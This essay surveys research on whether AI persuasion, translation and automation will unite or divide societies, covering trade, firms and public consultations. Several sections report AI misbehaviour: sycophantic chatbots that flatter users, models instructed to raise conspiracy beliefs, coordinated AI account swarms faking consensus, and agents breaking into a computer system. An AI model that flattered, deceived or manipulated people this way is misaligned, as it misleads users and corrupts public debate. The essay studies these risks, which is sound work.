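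AI can persuade people without dividing them. Suppose half of a country averages 40 on some issue and the other half averages 60. If a single campaign moves everyone up by 13 points, the gap is still 20. If rival campaigns each move their own side 13 points away from the other, the gap grows to 46. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A drop that large would shrink the gap to about 24 unless the campaigns kept talking to people.

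They may also gain little from tailoring their arguments to each person. An earlier study of nearly 77,000 people by Hackenburg and others (*Science*, December 2025) found that personalising arguments made them less than one point more persuasive. If the same facts persuade almost everyone, tailoring is a weaker cause of division than many people feared, though rival campaigns can still choose different facts.

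Persuasion can also recruit people to a joint effort. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

All these people had signed up for a paid study. If one adult in ten had such a conversation with an AI, the country's average opinion would move by about 1.4 points at first and 0.2 points some months later. That might swing a close election but is far too little to break up a state.

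### Fake crowds and general distrust

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about AI-run accounts that work together. One person could operate thousands of them. Each would keep its own identity and memory, vary its tone, and adapt to replies. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easier to detect.

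Such a swarm could pose as members of many communities and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Because people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, this would create a false agreement, which might last until someone exposed it. The swarm could instead divide people directly by telling each community a different story.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities and don't measure them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) also offers only a scenario, in which fake accounts in Africa might combine several cues of identity to pass as members of a cultural or political group. The best measurement is of a human-run operation, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. It had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. AI would reduce the need for paid staff, but a swarm would still have to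 get the attention of the other 99%. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can work together to break into a computer system, but persuading the public is a rather different task.

People who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing any of them. Schroeder and colleagues think some manipulators might welcome being caught, since exposure makes people doubt genuine accounts too. This distrust would hurt elections more than trade. A defeated candidate who claims fraud doesn't have to prove it if enough supporters think all evidence is worthless.

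There is some experimental evidence for this danger. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and two colleagues (2025) tested more than 15,000 Americans and found that politicians gained support by dismissing true reports of their scandals as misinformation. This worked against written reports but not against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection now. General distrust could send people back to professional journalists, giving them more facts in common, or into private groups, giving them fewer.

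### Chatbots that agree with their users

In AI, "sycophancy" is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already think. If chatbots tell every user that she is right, opinions should drift apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to give a stranger or whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, some of them chatted with an AI, and then all of them decided.

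The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things the user hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the gap to grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, most of this reduction disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot.

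This is good evidence about single conversations. But few of the decisions involved party loyalty, and the experiment did not test the effects of regularly discussing politics with the same chatbot over many months.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short dialogue with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that facts couldn't change such beliefs because they met emotional or social needs.

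In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed parts of the treatment one at a time to see which mattered. The 2,193 participants named a theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, usually at around 80. The AI then responded to their reasons for believing it.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue, first study | 10.9 |
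| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Exchange framed as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's aim disclosed beforehand | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence | 3.8 |
| Standard dialogue, second study | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, second study | 11.8 |
| Chat about something else, second study | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that made a large difference, so most of the effect seems to come from the facts. This is encouraging for common ground, because people don't have to trust the AI much or enjoy its company to be persuaded. When most of a person's friends and family shared the belief, it still fell by about seven points more than in the comparison group. But most people kept their theory. In the second study's standard dialogue, 23% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

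*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can also raise people's belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to mislead. An immediate correction brought belief below its starting level, and true arguments had more effect than false ones on what people were willing to post. So if accurate and misleading chatbots are both common, the accurate ones may have some advantage. That doesn't help people who hear only the misleading ones, and someone devoted to a theory may never ask a chatbot to argue against it.

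### A few models for everyone

Hundreds of millions of people now ask questions of a few similar models. These people may start to write and think more alike, even if no company tries to persuade them of anything. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Stories by writers who could take ideas from an AI were better on average but more similar to one another. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans.

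Opinions can shift in the same way. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that quietly favoured one answer were more likely to argue for that answer and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, more similar opinions would enlarge states only modestly. If the cost of difference fell by a fifth, the efficient number of countries in the earlier example would drop from five to about four and a half. Writing alike is also only weakly connected with wanting the same policies. Indians who write like Americans may not want American laws, and some might resent the influence.

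### Would chatbots undo what social media did?

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks chatbots will reverse much of the effect of social media, which let anyone reach an audience without going through experts or editors. He argues that chatbots return influence to expert opinion, and calls them "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). If he is right, millions of people will get their facts from similar sources, as they did when there were only a few television channels.

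In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch used survey data on Americans' opinions to test this idea in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. All the chatbots he tried nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT and some others leaned towards the centre-left.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objected that Burn-Murdoch used AI models to simulate the users, then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's. Rosen-Birch called the 20% arbitrary because it was based on trials in which AI was deliberately trying to persuade people.

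The formula also makes convergence very likely whatever the chatbots do. If two users at 20 and 80 on some scale both hear an answer of 50, they move to 26 and 74, and the gap between them falls from 60 points to 48. If the chatbot agrees completely with each of them, the gap stays at 60. It can widen only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users already were. So we can learn from the exercise that the chatbots didn't simply echo their users, but very little about how much real people would change.

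Brady and Finkel object in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that the business model matters more than the technology. Social media companies earned money from attention, and outrage held attention. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in early 2026, so its owner now has a similar reason to keep people talking, and flattery may be a good way to do it. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are some evidence against this. Their participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and a comparison of 54 other models showed no steady rise in sycophancy. But people say they dislike outrage and click on it anyway, so the time they spend with a chatbot may be a better guide than their ratings to what an advertiser would reward.

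A further objection, raised in MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?*, is that people use social media to settle who they are and where they belong, and a private chat can't replace that, however good the chatbot is. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that democracy depends on lasting publics, so it matters how AI changes them and not just how well it helps people deliberate. Two neighbours could accept the same facts about immigration from the same chatbot and still belong to parties that despise each other.

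### Outside the laboratory

Even for social media, which researchers have had 20 years to study, the evidence of division is mixed. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argues that the platforms mostly revealed popular views that editors used to keep out. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users less content from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 American election, and polarisation didn't measurably change.

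Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues got a different result in 2024. They reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days, and seeing fewer hostile political posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Perhaps hostility does more harm than hearing only one's own side. Neither experiment can show what happens when everyone in a country uses the platforms for years, because there is no comparable country without them.

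The nearest thing to population data on chatbots comes from one online forum. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Liberal and conservative authors each moved further towards their own side, by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most comments lie so close to the middle that this shift would move a typical one into the most extreme 30% on its side. Replies that seemed to be written by ChatGPT tended to echo the post they answered. Hostility on the forum fell over the same period.

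If both results are right, ideological polarisation rose while affective polarisation fell, and people on the forum may have become more tolerant of disagreement. But Wang and colleagues inferred commenters' political leaning from whether they used the vocabulary of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. By this measure, conservative-leaning users wrote half of all comments, even though the forum has a reputation for leaning left. The method may therefore be measuring a change in wording more than a change in belief. And if a chatbot wrote a comment, its polite tone may not be the user's own.

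Nobody seems to have followed a whole country's opinions over time while recording who used chatbots and what for. There are no comparable data on swarms either, because a successful swarm would be hard to detect. The trials show that AI can change minds in either direction, but its net effect on any national public is unknown.

### How states made nations

In *Nation Building and AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Fouka and Reich (2024) review how states have used schools to give people a common identity. Schools can teach a national story, a national language and particular values, and they can put children from different groups in the same classroom.

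France is the best-documented case. Laws of 1833 required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to have a school that taught in French, when many people spoke other languages. Researchers compared municipalities on either side of that threshold and found that the schools spread French and strengthened national identity well into the twentieth century. Smaller efforts can work too. In Mexico, students from marginalised schools who took a five-hour tour of museums and monuments were afterwards more likely to identify with Mexican culture and to volunteer to clean up streets and parks.

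Broadcasting has had effects similar to those Fouka and Reich describe. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand (2019) compared Rwandan villages that could receive government radio with villages where mountains blocked the signal. In the villages with reception, people paid less attention to who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, and trusted the other group more.

Pressure to assimilate can also backfire. After the First World War, some American states banned teaching in German. German immigrants responded by teaching their children more German culture, for instance by sending them to Lutheran Sunday schools. The children who grew up under the bans were more likely to marry other German Americans and less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War.

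AI could make nation building easier. It could tutor each child in the national language and work the national story into every subject, even mathematics. It might also narrow the gaps in schooling that keep ethnic groups apart, which Fouka and Reich consider a more benign route to cohesion. And it would reduce the state's dependence on teachers, who sometimes refuse to teach the curriculum they are given. An AI tutor would refuse only if its developers had built it to. When a Finnish municipality tried a Marxist curriculum in the 1970s, teachers kept it from the 15-year-olds.

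The same tutors could weaken a nation. Pupils come to feel they belong together partly because they sit through the same lessons for years, and 30 children with 30 personal tutors share less than a class with one teacher. Children in nineteenth-century France also had good reason to learn French, because it opened up government jobs. If translation software let people hold those jobs in any language, they would have less reason to learn a common one.

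Governments would also find it hard to tell whether AI was helping, because a test can show whether a pupil knows the constitution but not whether she feels loyal to the country.

### National models

Some governments want AI models that reflect their values. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures, and found that their judgments varied with the model's country of origin and with whether the question was in English or Chinese.

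National AI models could plausibly unite people within a country while dividing them from people in other countries, as national school systems did. No study has tested this. If it happened, the largest states would become easier to hold together, but their citizens would find it harder to accept a treaty or a common defence with people who had learned a different account of the last war. Trade would suffer less than treaties or common defence.

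A single official model would work worst in countries with strong minorities. India's would have to take a position on language and religion that many Indians reject, and the German-American case suggests how they might respond. People can also use foreign models unless the state blocks access, which China does much more effectively than India.

In the United States, AI might divide people by party rather than by country. If Republicans came to prefer Grok and Democrats ChatGPT, each side would consult a model that leaned towards its own views. Both models might still move their users towards the centre, as in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, but Americans would no longer get the same answers.

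## What translation, agent markets and firms show so far

Opinions are hard to track across a whole country, but sales, payrolls and public consultations leave records that can help show whether AI has led more people to cooperate or has mostly lowered costs for people who already did. Markets where AI agents do the bargaining hardly exist outside trials such as Anthropic's, so for now the best evidence on markets comes from people who trade for themselves and use AI to understand one another.

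### Better translation on eBay

Until 2014, eBay translated listing titles for foreign buyers with Microsoft's Bing Translator. It then switched to its own machine-learning system, starting with English and Spanish. Experts accepted 90% of the new Spanish titles, up from 82%.

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (2019), used eBay's records to measure how a new machine translation system affected exports. Only some pairs of countries could use the system, and its introduction didn't depend on other changes to the business, so it was close to a natural experiment. Exports rose by 10.9% where people had the better translations.

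The length of the titles provides a second check. Trade increased by 1.06% for each additional word in a title, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. If exchange rates had caused the growth, for example, there would be no obvious reason for trade to grow more for items with longer titles.

Distance also reduces trade on eBay, and the researchers calculated that the new software had the same effect as making the world 26% smaller. This is a large effect for a modest improvement, since buyers already had translations and most were acceptable. Only 10% of the titles were still unacceptable after the switch, so even perfect titles might not add much more than the first improvement did. Newer language models can also translate messages between buyers and sellers, which the study didn't test.

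An earlier version of the study put the increase at 17.5%, and people still quote that figure. In that version revenue rose by 13.1%, so the average item sold was about 4% cheaper than before. Perhaps better translation mattered most for cheap items, which people won't buy if they have to work to understand the description.

None of these numbers shows how many people were trading. If 1,000 sales became 1,109, the extra 109 could have come from new customers or from existing customers who bought more. But most buyers and sellers on eBay are strangers, so many of the extra sales were probably between people who would not otherwise have dealt with each other. Such sales widen the market, though a single purchase requires very little cooperation from either side.

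Brynjolfsson warned against generalising from eBay, which only had to replace one piece of software. Most companies have to reorganise their work before AI helps them much.

### Contact across languages since then

There is much less evidence on translation by language models. Most of it measures audiences or output, and neither is the same as cooperation.

YouTube now offers creators automatic dubbing. In September 2025 it said that creators who had added audio tracks in other languages got more than a quarter of their viewing time from people listening in those languages. These creators had chosen to take part, and some had paid human voice actors. Viewers may learn something useful from a dubbed video, but they can watch it without agreeing on anything with its creator.

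In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (RedNote) within days, and the company quickly added a translation button. Much of the early conversation was friendly. People swapped pictures of their cats and compared grocery bills. But the Americans had joined out of curiosity or defiance, the app removed posts on sensitive subjects, and many of the newcomers seem to have left once TikTok was safe. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Americans and Chinese would get on if translation put them in each other's feeds every day.

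Translation can also start a conflict. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, because Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Mistakes like this should become rarer as translation improves, but people will still be able to read real insults in translation. No large study seems to have measured whether translated exchanges lead to more cooperation or more hostility.

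Scientists have a stronger reason to work together than strangers on social media do. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* on about two million papers that researchers had posted online. Authors whose writing showed signs of AI use went on to post between a third and three-fifths more papers, depending on the archive. The increase was larger for researchers in Asia, many of whom write in English as a second language. But researchers who adopt AI may be the ones who were about to write more anyway. The study also counted papers rather than measuring collaboration. A chemist in Osaka who can write good English with AI may need a foreign co-author less than before, even if one is now easier to find.

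People may also stop learning languages. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 American local labour markets and found that employers' demand for foreign-language skills grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that machine translation prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. When software replaces a translator, the two people who needed one can deal with each other more cheaply, and one fewer person is involved.

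Enrolment in foreign languages at American colleges fell by nearly 17% between 2016 and 2021, but that was before ChatGPT was released. Enrolment in Korean grew by more than a third over the same period, presumably because students liked Korean music and television. So some people learn a language to belong to a group, and translation software doesn't remove that reason.

### The forecast for world trade

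The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* projects that world trade in 2040 will be 34% to 37% higher than it would have been without AI, or about two extra percentage points of growth a year. In October 2025 the WTO expected trade in goods to grow by 2.4% that year, so AI would have to nearly double that pace and keep it up for 15 years.

The economists used a model of the world economy and added an industry that sells AI services. They assumed AI raises productivity by 0.68 percentage points a year, the middle of a range from 0.07 to 1.24, and lowers the costs of translation, shipping, customs paperwork and enforcing contracts. About half of the extra trade comes from these lower costs. The other half comes from higher productivity and from demand for AI services, which a few regions produce and everyone else has to import.

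The four scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up.

| Scenario | Low-income exports | Middle-income exports | High-income exports | World trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | +24% | +33% | +36% | +34% |
| Better digital infrastructure | +30% | +36% | +36% | +36% |
| Better infrastructure and wider AI use | +32% | +38% | +36% | +37% |
| Catch-up in AI services only | +30% | +36% | +36% | +36% |

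Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, call this the "40 by 40" effect, although they project only 34% to 37%. That narrow range makes the forecast look more certain than it is. A year earlier, the WTO had projected only 14%. The new figure is more than twice as high mainly because the economists added the AI services industry, faster productivity growth and more ways for AI to lower trade costs to their model. A reader who doubts those additions has good reason to prefer the older number.

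Even if the forecast is right, the value of trade could rise without many more people taking part. The fastest growth it predicts, up to 42%, is in services that companies can deliver online. If a Kenyan insurer with 500 staff starts paying an American company for a chatbot, trade rises but hardly anyone new is involved. A potter in Ghana who finds her first customers abroad because software handles the letters and customs forms adds much less to the value of trade, but she is new to the international market.

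The WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce surveyed 158 businesses in March 2025. About half used AI, and nearly nine in ten of those said it helped their trade. When they listed the benefits, 22% of the answers were about trading more efficiently and 10% were about gaining foreign customers. So firms seem to have used AI first to do their existing trade more efficiently, although some also reached new people.

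Of the small firms (those with fewer than 250 employees), 37% thought AI could cut their communication costs by more than half, compared with 11% of larger firms. These figures are expectations, and the sample is small, with only about ten firms from North America. Small firms have the most to gain in new customers, but they were less likely to be using AI at all (41%, against more than 60% of large firms).

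### Doing the work at home

Trade could also shrink if AI does work that companies now buy from abroad. Suppose an American bank pays 1,000 people in Manila to answer its customers' calls. If the bank switches to a less expensive AI system in Virginia, it stops cooperating with those 1,000 people across the Pacific. Cheaper communication doesn't help them, because the bank no longer needs them to talk to its customers.

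IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarises a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, in which AI's effect depends on how capable it is. Advanced economies now specialise in solving hard problems, while emerging economies do more of the routine work. If AI can only do routine work, firms in emerging economies can use it as extra staff and promote their best people to harder problems. These countries might even start exporting expertise. If AI can solve hard problems, advanced economies gain most, since they have most of the data centres. They can then offer more expert work and need more routine work from abroad to complement it.

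Trade continues in both cases, though who sells what changes, so Ide and Talamas don't predict a general retreat behind borders. But the second case depends on people still having routine work to do. In their related work on single firms, AI that can work by itself for days may replace the least knowledgeable employees, and the same could presumably happen to the staff in Manila.

Research on industrial robots gives conflicting evidence on whether automation in rich countries reduces their imports from poorer ones. Erhan Artuc and colleagues at the World Bank found that rich countries which installed more robots bought more from poorer countries, because their factories expanded and needed more parts and materials. Marius Faber found that American robots reduced both Mexico's exports to the United States and employment in Mexico. Both could be true, since a factory that uses robots instead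 of Mexican assembly workers may still buy Chilean copper. AI that replaces call-center workers, by contrast, needs few inputs from the places where they worked.

### What is in the trade figures

AI accounted for a large part of the growth in world trade in 2025, mostly because companies were buying the equipment to run it. McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2026) attributes a third of the year's growth to exports of semiconductors and data-centre equipment.

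The pattern is even clearer in the United States. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, found that imports of these products had risen 73% since 2023, while all other imports had risen 3%. AI products made up 23% of imports in 2025, so they must account for about four-fifths of the growth in imports since 2023. About half of American trade in them was with Mexico and Taiwan. Importing servers greatly raises the value of trade but brings very few more people into it.

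Some of the gap between the 73% and the 3% is due to tariffs. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* (2026) reports an effective tariff of 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on everything else. The WTO's *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025) adds that importers rushed to buy goods before new tariffs took effect, which moved some of 2026's trade into 2025.

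Governments and companies were also choosing different partners. McKinsey Global Institute found that advanced economies and China had shifted trade away from politically distant countries. Trade could therefore fall even as the feasible market grew. For example, these figures could show less trade between the United States and China even if better translation had doubled the number of Americans who could comfortably deal with Chinese suppliers.

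To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare sellers who received a tool with similar sellers who didn't, under the same tariffs, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for eBay. National totals can't separate them, even with more years of data.

### More sales, not always more staff

Models of the firm predict anything from tiny companies to a single giant one. Most of the evidence so far is about older computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review it for signs that information technology has moved decisions to headquarters.

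In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to give away samples. Each manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its shops to its head office by satellite from 1987, and its central buyers then decided what each shop would stock.

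Chains like these took over much of American retailing. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of the industry's sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to about a third. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. Because jobs moved with the sales, more people came to work under one set of rules, as the model of cafés and their headquarters predicts, though many of them had already worked in shops for a different owner.

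Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that American firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not headcount. The ten most valuable American companies now make up about 38% of the stock market, twice their share in 2010, but market value doesn't measure how many people work together.

By contrast, American firms that invested early in AI itself grew faster. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) used job records to identify which firms hired AI specialists between 2010 and 2018, and found that those that hired noticeably more of them grew by roughly an extra 20% over the period, in both staff and sales. At that time firms mainly used AI to develop new products, which need people to make and sell them. Fast-growing firms can also better afford specialists, so growth may have caused some of the hiring.

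Newer AI can stand in for a colleague. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees spent a day on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39. Among people using AI, then, adding a partner improved solutions by only 0.02 standard deviations. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce one of the very best solutions, so a company that needs one excellent idea might still have people work in pairs.

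Programmers have reacted in a similar way. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gave its coding assistant free to the maintainers of popular open-source projects. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) compared developers just above the cut-off for free access with those just below it. Those who got the assistant spent relatively more of their effort on coding (up 12%) and less on managing projects (down 25%). They also did more of their work alone, although nobody left the community. If this shift towards working alone continued for years, people might cooperate less even if the community stayed the same size.

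Companies also seem to have fewer managers per employee. Gallup, the polling company, found that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. AI may have made managing easier, which would let firms grow, but companies could just as well have cut managers to save money and left the remaining ones overworked.

### One founder, or two million employees

Carta, which keeps ownership records for American start-ups, reports that 24% of new ones had a single founder in 2019 and 36% in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence for the one-person, billion-dollar company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted, because a founder without a partner can still hire a hundred people. The figures also cover only start-ups that use Carta, and remote work or a wave of redundancies could have caused the increase instead of AI.

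Even before ChatGPT, more than four in five American businesses had no employees. Yet over half of private-company employees work for a firm with at least 500 staff. If a million people each set up a one-person business, the average firm would get smaller, but the largest might stay the same size.

Walmart is a better example for the largest group, because it employs about 2.1 million people, more than any other private company. In September 2025 it said it expected to keep that number flat for the next three years while its sales grew, partly because AI would change nearly every job. If that happens, the largest firm will reach more customers with the same number of staff.

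Three years may not be long enough to judge. Brynjolfsson argues that productivity follows a "J-curve" after a major invention. It seems to dip while companies spend money on retraining and reorganising, and grows quickly only later. Headcount could also change direction, since a firm may hire people to install AI and then need fewer of them, or cut jobs too early and have to hire again. We can't tell from 2025 or 2026 data whether a change in headcount is lasting or one of these temporary shifts.

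### Asking thousands of people at once

Governments have begun to use AI to read what the public tells them. In a British test in 2025, a program called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. It took about two hours and cost £240, or roughly half a penny per response, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The program saved civil servants a lot of time and money, but it did not bring more people into the consultation, because the responses had come in without any help from AI. Cheaper reading might encourage governments to consult more often, but it might also encourage campaigners to send in thousands of AI-written responses.

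Bowling Green, Kentucky, involved more people than a public meeting could. For about a month in early 2025, residents of the city and surrounding county suggested ideas for the next 25 years and voted on one another's. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements, and Google's AI summarised the results. The average participant voted on about 130 statements, roughly 3% of the total. More than half of the statements, including ideas about health care and restaurants, won at least 80% agreement.

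About one in twenty county residents took part, and they were self-selected. They participated anonymously, which probably encouraged frankness but makes it hard to know who was missing. The results were advice for local planners. It was also fairly easy to agree that the town needs more restaurants, since nobody had to say what they would give up to pay for anything.

In 2024, fraudsters in Taiwan were using AI-made videos of celebrities to sell fake investments. The government texted 200,000 random numbers and picked about 450 volunteers to match the population by age and region. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten, with software running and summarising the discussions. Only about 0.2% of the people who got a message took part, and they were unusually willing to spend a day on it, which the matching can't correct for. Still, parliament passed a law against such fraud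 that July. It made online platforms responsible for checking their advertisers, and it applied even to companies that had not agreed to it.

These projects grew out of vTaiwan, a process that Taiwanese volunteers and officials set up in 2014. It used Polis, a program that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. Polis then groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that win support in every group. In 2015 this helped the government settle a dispute between taxi drivers and Uber, and the resulting rules let Uber operate with licensed, insured drivers. By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and the government had acted on about 80% of them. Turnout was often low, with only about 450 people taking part in the discussion of online alcohol sales. The government never had to follow the results, and it used vTaiwan much less in later years.

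France had already shown in 2019 that a government could consult people on a large scale. After months of protests by the "yellow vests", President Emmanuel Macron held a national debate that drew nearly two million contributions online, and a contractor used software to classify them. But the people who took part were older and better educated than the protesters. Macron cut income tax afterwards, but he had ruled out in advance bringing back the wealth tax, which many protesters wanted most.

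## Which observations would tell the outcomes apart

More people will probably join consultations and buy from abroad at first, whether AI eventually enlarges human groups or makes them unnecessary. Measures that would move in different directions under the two outcomes are more useful.

### Eight measures

The table compares four outcomes: human groups grow, human groups divide, large organisations contain few people, and people could form large groups but no longer need to. The directions are judgments about what would happen over ten or twenty years.

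The baselines come from several bodies. The European Commission (2026) tracks how much tax comes from labour, and NATO counts its members' military personnel. The US National Science Foundation tracks scientific papers with authors in more than one country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty that bans them. The American National Election Studies (ANES) ask voters to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

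| Measure | Groups grow | Groups divide | Few people inside | Groups people no longer need | Latest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the largest firms as sales grow | Up | Down, as firms split | Down sharply | Down | Walmart: about 2.1 million in 2025 |
| Joint work across languages | Up | Down | Down | Up, then down | National Science Foundation: 23% of papers international in 2022 |
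| Membership, depth and survival of verified treaties | Up | Down | Little change | Little change | OPCW: 193 states; New START expired in 2026 |
| Mergers and secessions | More mergers | More secessions | Little change | Little change | Newest UN member: South Sudan, 2011 |
| Labour's share of tax revenue | Little change | Little change | Down | Down | European Commission: 51.5% in the EU in 2024 |
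| Soldiers and police | Little change | Up | Down | Down | NATO: 3.41 million military personnel in 2024 |
| Warmth between rival groups | Up | Down | Little change | Uncertain | ANES: about 20 out of 100 between American parties in 2020 |
| Turnout when a large group is suddenly useful again | High | High, but only for one's own side | Uncertain | High | No standard measure |

Organisations with few people and groups that people no longer need would look alike on most of these measures, because in both cases firms and armies shrink and less tax comes from work. The clearest difference might appear in an emergency, such as a flood that cut the power to the machines that normally protect a town. If thousands of residents came out and organised themselves, that would show the town had kept an ability to cooperate that it rarely used.

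The number of members is a poor measure of a treaty. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. If AI makes new treaties possible, we should expect them to allow more intrusive checks or limit things that governments couldn't check before.

World trade isn't in the table because a fall would fit too many outcomes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries rely less on trade as robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing. Trade would also fall if the world divided into hostile blocs.

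### Taxes, soldiers and who decides

Kulveit and colleagues worry that states serve people partly because states depend on them, and taxes on labour are a regular measure of that dependence. So far these taxes aren't falling. Labour's share of EU tax revenue rose slightly in 2024, from 51.1%. In the mostly rich countries covered by the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), personal income tax and social security contributions averaged 11.3% of GDP in 1965 and 17% in 2023, though the average now includes more countries.

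A sharp fall within one country in the share of tax revenue from these two taxes would be more informative than the level of that share. The two taxes bring in 64% of tax revenue in the United States and only 15% in Chile, which relies heavily on sales taxes, yet both countries hold competitive elections.

Tax rates can mislead because a government can raise its rate on wages and still collect a smaller share of the economy from them. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016. But if wages fell from half of the economy to a quarter, a government that raised its tax rate on them from 35% to 40% would collect 10% of the economy instead of 17.5%.

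Income tax also doesn't come only from work. In five of the 29 countries the OECD (2025) studied, employees' pay provided only 40–60% of income tax. In Italy, nearly 30% came from pensions and benefits. A government that no longer needed anyone's labour could still collect a lot of income tax if it paid everyone an income from AI profits and then taxed that income.

Armies present a similar problem. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that drone swarms and autonomous weapons are now routine in armed conflicts. Yet NATO's military personnel rose from 3.23 million in 2014 to 3.41 million in 2024. New members account for about a third of the increase, and Poland for most of the rest.

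CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* finds that the average member's spending on personnel fell from almost 60% of its defence budget in 2014 to 35% in 2025. That share can fall even as an army grows. In Poland, it fell from 51% to 30% between 2014 and 2024 while the number of soldiers more than doubled, because Poland also bought a lot of equipment. Headcounts are therefore the better measure of whether countries are moving away from soldiers.

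An army's headcount can fall because it struggles to recruit and keep staff, even if it needs as many people as before. The House of Lords Library describes a long decline in Britain's trained forces and a plan to use more autonomous systems, but also trouble with recruiting and keeping staff. Counting unfilled posts would help separate a shortage of staff from a reduced need for them. Police need a separate count, because a government might replace soldiers with drones and hire more officers to control its own citizens. England and Wales had about 147,000 police officers in March 2024.

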